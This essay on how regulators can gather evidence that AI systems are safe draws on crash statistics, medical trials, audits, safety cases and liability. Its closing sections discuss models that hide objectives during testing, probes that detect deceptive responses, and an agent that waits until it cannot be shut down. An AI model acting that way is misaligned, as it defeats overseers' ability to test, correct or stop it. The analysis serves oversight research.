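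A clean-record test also fails many fleets that are safer than human drivers. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22 percent chance of finishing without one. Even a fleet ten times safer than human drivers would fail about a quarter of the time. The regulator could allow one death, but would then have to require about 435 million miles.

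The calculation assumes that nobody knew anything about the car before its first mile. A contributor to the online discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), whose team had reworked the problem, objected that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road. A more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the earlier evidence. Suppose that evidence leaves a 90 percent chance that a car causes 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles and a 10 percent chance that it causes 2. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance of the higher rate falls to about 1.6 percent. The regulator learns a lot from a much shorter distance, but only if she has good grounds for the initial 10 percent estimate.

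The rule of three also assumes that the car and its surroundings don't change, though the contributor accepted that they normally do. The calculation is still a useful check, because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is too optimistic.

### Driverless cars on the road

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. That project became Waymo, and by June 2026 Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That many miles is enough to measure the rates of the more common kinds of crash well.

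*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas and years. It is an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The study leaves out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers | 95 percent confidence interval |
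|---|---|---|---|
| All that a person would probably report to police | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but this is weak evidence about its death rate. Human drivers average about 1.1 fatal crashes per 50 million miles, so they would have had a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

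Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected under its benchmark for human drivers. The company adjusts that benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so these figures don't show how its cars compare with human drivers on deaths alone.

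Some of the benefit comes from cars driving empty, which reduces injuries without any improvement in driving. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also gives crash rates that vary by city, from 76 percent below those of human drivers in Phoenix to 35 percent below in San Francisco and 4 percent above in Austin, where the sample was small. A regulator in a new city therefore has good reason to expect fewer crashes, but should not assume the reduction will match the average.

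Researchers can make these comparisons only because Waymo volunteers its mileage. Other companies have to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Even for Waymo, Teoh and colleagues had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and read each incident description to judge whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. They consider this method unsustainable as fleets grow and recommend that companies report their mileage by month and place. Reporting it would cost little compared with running a fleet.

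Good outcome evidence also doesn't help a developer until someone accepts it. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurers' association NAMIC still wants credible data on the frequency, size and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers price automated driving differently.

### Mammograms and hurricanes

A randomised trial can show what an opaque system does for patients without anyone having to explain how it works. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, AI software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

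The trial's final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening found 338 of the 420 cancers in the AI group (80.5 percent) and 262 of the 355 in the other group (73.8 percent), with similar rates of false alarms. In earlier results, the AI reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. Doctors later diagnosed slightly fewer cancers between screenings in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The confidence interval for this difference is 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the trial is good evidence that screening with AI doesn't miss many more of these cancers, but not that it misses fewer.

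This design avoids the mistake that made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data, because it compares patients whose care included the AI with similar patients whose care did not. But it is slow. The women had their scans in 2021 and 2022, three to five years before the final results, and developers may have replaced the software by then. The trial also tested AI working with radiologists, so it can't justify removing them.

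Weather forecasters learn much sooner whether a prediction was right. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, including one from Google DeepMind that predicted storms' paths very accurately that season. Forecasters can't trace the AI model's predictions through equations for air and heat, as they can with a conventional weather model, but they can measure how far each storm was from its predicted position.

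Weather forecasting is unusually well suited to this kind of evidence because forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right, and the forecast doesn't change the storm. They can also run a new model alongside the old ones before anyone relies on it, so its early mistakes do no harm. But forecasts for the same storm tend to be wrong together, so a season of them provides less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. A model with a good average record can also perform poorly on an unusual storm.

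None of these advantages apply to catastrophes. To show from a clean record that an AI system had less than a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster, a regulator would need 30,000 years of use, by the rule of three. She can't run a rehearsal that is both realistic and harmless, and the first failure would be the harm she wanted to prevent. If the danger is misuse, ordinary use is also a poor guide, because attackers will look for the cases in which safeguards fail.

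### Releasing a system in stages

A regulator can allow a small number of uses of C instead of approving it for everyone or refusing it. She can then allow more if harm stays below a limit set in advance.

Suppose the regulator first allows 10,000 prescriptions and withdraws C if it causes a third serious harm. The chance of wrongly withdrawing C is about 2 percent if its true rate is 6 per 100,000, and the chance of withdrawing it is 94 percent if the rate is 60. A second stage of 100,000 prescriptions, ending at the fifteenth harm, would almost certainly catch a bad system that got through the first. On average, a bad C would cause about 4 harms before being withdrawn, compared with 600 if the regulator had approved it for a million prescriptions on the developer's word. Because these limits cap the losses, she can accept much more doubt than the break-even test allows for full approval.

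The calculation assumes that hospitals notice and report every harm. If they report only half, the chance of catching a bad C in the first stage falls from 94 to 58 percent. Slow reports also weaken the limit unless the regulator waits for them before moving to the next stage. If the harm is a cancer that takes two years to appear, an expansion that waits at each stage could take most of a decade.

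Besides preset limits, Konrad and colleagues would require a named person who decides whether to withdraw the system, and a record of how quickly action follows a breach. Deciding these early matters because withdrawal gets harder as hospitals come to depend on a system. A regulator who sets the limit only after seeing bad results will face pressure to excuse them. The change control plans for medical AI likewise set rules for updates in advance.

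Withdrawal also has to be physically possible. *Certified Safe* recounts how an American company sold a new liquid medicine in 1937 without testing whether it was poisonous. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the bottles, but more than 100 people died. An AI company can much more easily switch off a system that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model for anyone to download, it can't retrieve the copies.

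For the most advanced models, *Certified Safe* proposes stages modeled on the FAA's certification of aircraft designs, beginning before training. A developer would first need permission to train the model. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on requirements and an experiment to test each one. A model that passed would receive a document stating where the developer could deploy it and which precautions had to continue. The early start matters because a company could use a dangerous model internally without releasing it.

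Stages offer little protection, however, if one malicious user could cause a catastrophe during the first of them.

### Giving auditors access

An independent auditor could examine private evidence from C's developer and report to the regulator without making the company's secrets public. Brundage and colleagues describe how much access each of their four assurance levels would require.

| Level | Length of audit | What auditors can examine | What the audit adds |
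|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, and limited internal information | Finds dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents |
| 2 | At least several months | Some model internals, training and test logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Finds negligence and selective reporting of test results |
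| 3 | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related communications | Follows major decisions as the company makes them |
| 4 | Continuous | All relevant systems, hardware and facilities, including unannounced inspections | Looks for active attempts to deceive the auditors |

A level 1 audit would help C only a little, because the auditors would still accept most of the developer's statements without checking them. They could also miss abilities that only a skilled tester can bring out. At level 2, they could repeat some of the developer's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

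Auditors who repeat a sample of a developer's tests are more likely to catch widespread misreporting than a few false results. If a developer submits 200 test results, 20 of them false, and auditors repeat 20 tests chosen at random, they have an 89 percent chance of repeating at least one that was falsely reported. If only 2 results are false, the chance is 19 percent. Auditors also can't recover data that the developer never collected. If C's developer hasn't measured its error rate for children, an audit can reveal that the measurement is missing, but someone still has to make it.

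Deep audits take a lot of staff time and require a company to trust outsiders with valuable secrets. If the company also chooses and pays the auditors, they have a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a separate body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation. When the regulator has one narrow concern, something like the targeted summaries of credit models might be much less burdensome.

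An audit's conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include its assumptions and lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. They expected level 2 audits to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily.

### Combining evidence in a safety case

C's developer may have several pieces of evidence that are convincing together but not separately. A safety case lets it show how they fit. To argue that C causes fewer than 10 serious harms per 100,000 prescriptions, it might make four claims:

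- C caused fewer than 10 in tests.
- The test prescriptions resemble those in hospitals.
- Pharmacists use C in the way the developer intended.
- Monitoring will detect any rise in harm soon enough to withdraw C.

The regulator can then ask for evidence on each claim. If she doubts only the second claim, the developer can collect prescriptions from more hospitals instead of starting again. This is fairer to unusual systems than a fixed checklist, because the developer can choose the evidence that suits its system.

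A safety case can look stronger than it is, however. If an argument depends on five independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77 percent. The people preparing a safety case may also assume its conclusion from the start. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work largely as a paperwork exercise.

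OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026. A safety case gives a company's own reviewers a specific argument to challenge, but it is much less useful to an outside regulator who can't check the evidence. A level 2 audit would help, since Brundage and colleagues expect the auditors to verify most or all of a company's safety case.

### Adding a proven backup

Engineers can sometimes avoid proving that a complicated controller is safe by adding a simple backup that takes over when danger is close, a conventional practice in aircraft. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 30 metres per second over flat ground and can pull up at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 90 metres to stop descending, plus 30 metres to allow for a one-second delay. A backup that takes over at 120 metres prevents a crash whatever the main controller does, provided its sensors and the aircraft's controls work. Engineers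 can prove this without understanding the main controller.

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses a similar arrangement for cars. Engineers can give strong assurance that an automatic emergency brake works in limited conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But the system may brake unnecessarily, and braking hard can cause a rear-end collision. The system also does nothing about other hazards.

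They suggest a third system between the main controller and the emergency brake. Suppose the main controller identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would stop the car sharply at the last moment. The middle system might recognize the object as a possible hazard earlier and change lanes. Engineers can't prove that the middle system is safe, because it also relies on machine learning, but it only has to reduce how often the emergency brake acts.

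A backup proves that a system will avoid one particular hazard, so someone must be able to define that hazard. For C, a simple program could block every dose above a fixed limit, but none could catch every dangerous drug combination, which is why hospitals need C. Bloomfield and Rushby see a greater difficulty with general-purpose language models, because the designers don't know how people will use them and so can't anticipate the specific hazards.

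### Making developers pay for harm

A developer that has to pay for the harm its system causes has a reason to act on what it knows about the system, even if it can't prove any of it to others beforehand. Suppose developers earn £12 million per 100,000 uses and pay £1 million for each serious harm. Over that many uses, C causes 6 harms, so its developer makes £6 million, while D causes 30, so its developer loses £18 million. If both developers know their own systems' rates, C's developer will sell its system and D's will stay out of the market.

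Liability is much less useful if D's developer sincerely believes that D's rate is 6, because the developer will put D on the market and learn the true rate only after people have been harmed. Victims also have to prove that the system caused the harm. If some harms go unproven, each payment has to be larger, as with a developer's guarantee to a hospital.

The biggest problem is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a firm worth £1 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a £100 billion disaster. The expected harm is £100 million a year, but the firm expects to pay only £1 million, because a disaster would bankrupt it. A safeguard that removed the danger for £20 million a year would save society far more than it cost, but the firm's owners would lose money by buying it. Lawyers and economists call such a firm judgment-proof.

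Compulsory insurance would make more money available, but few insurers could cover £100 billion, and they would want much the same evidence as a regulator. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages after smaller accidents that could have become disasters, so that firms would pay while they still can. This would work only if dangerous systems had small accidents before a disaster.

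### Whether regulators need to look inside the model

Most of these remedies involve judging a system by its behaviour, its results or its developer's conduct. Two papers from May 2026 seem to disagree about whether that can be enough.

Konrad and colleagues would let regulators authorise an AI system without understanding its internals. They compare this with licensing a surgeon, which doesn't require a theory of how her mind works. It relies on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw the licence. Because AI can be good at one task and bad at a similar one, they would authorise each use separately and require six things:

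- a defined use
- outputs that someone independent can check
- monitoring
- a responsible party
- a way to appeal
- preset conditions for withdrawal

If any one is missing, the system can't be authorised for that use, however good the other evidence is.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) object that tests of behaviour can't show that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides its objective whenever it is tested will get the same results as a model that has none. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the model would pass every test either way. After the model passes a thousand tests, the regulator should still think the chance is 10 percent.

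The objection is weaker if the model conceals its objective imperfectly. If a model with a hidden objective fails to detect one test in ten, and misbehaves whenever it does, passing 20 tests reduces the probability that a model has such an objective from 10 percent to about 1.3 percent. But if the model misbehaves only in response to a signal that no tester has thought of, more tests of the same kind add no evidence.

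Evidence from inside the model could distinguish the two cases. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which linear probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Even this would be hard to use as proof. If 100 responses in 100,000 were deceptive, a probe with those error rates would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest ones. A developer might also train its model to avoid being flagged without making it safer.

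Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose a voluntary pilot that combines three kinds of evidence. Developers would train a probe, alter parts of the model's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changed, and compare the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment and publish the results, including failures. They think the simpler parts are feasible for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but that the full procedure is not yet feasible for the largest models.

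The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Konrad and colleagues accept that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, while Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to measure bias and robustness and to show that a model has some ability.

Konrad and colleagues are right about harms that people can count and correct, such as missed drug combinations, ordinary crashes and wrongly refused loans. If the harm shows up soon enough for the regulator to withdraw the system, she doesn't need to know what caused it inside the model. Their approach would give C a fair chance without letting D stay in use for long.

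Seth and Sankarapu are right about harms that a model could delay until it could no longer be withdrawn. Suppose an AI agent runs a company's computer systems and has a hidden objective that it will pursue only once nobody can shut it down. Years of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of safety, and a preset limit on harm would take effect too late. But internal methods can't yet prove that a large model has no such objective. Until they can, a regulator has to refuse that use or restrict what the model could do if it had one, and those restrictions could fail.

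### Matching the evidence to the harm

| Type of harm | Most useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Common errors that show up quickly, such as missed drug combinations | Harm counts from a staged release | Hospitals may not notice or report the harm |
| Errors that take years to show up, such as missed cancers | A randomised trial, followed by monitoring | The results may describe an old version |
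| Rare accidents with a well-understood physical cause, such as flying into the ground | A proven backup controller, with a safety case for the whole system | The backup doesn't cover other hazards |
| Harm from careless or misreported safety work | An independent audit at level 2 or above | Auditors may miss a few false results |
| Harm that the developer can predict and afford to pay for | Liability for outcomes | Victims may not be able to trace the harm to the system |
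| Catastrophic misuse | Skilled independent attempts to bypass the safeguards, with limits on who has access | Attackers may find a method that nobody tested |
| Catastrophe caused by a hidden objective | Internal inspection and behavioural tests, with strict limits on what the model can do | No current method can prove that the objective is absent |
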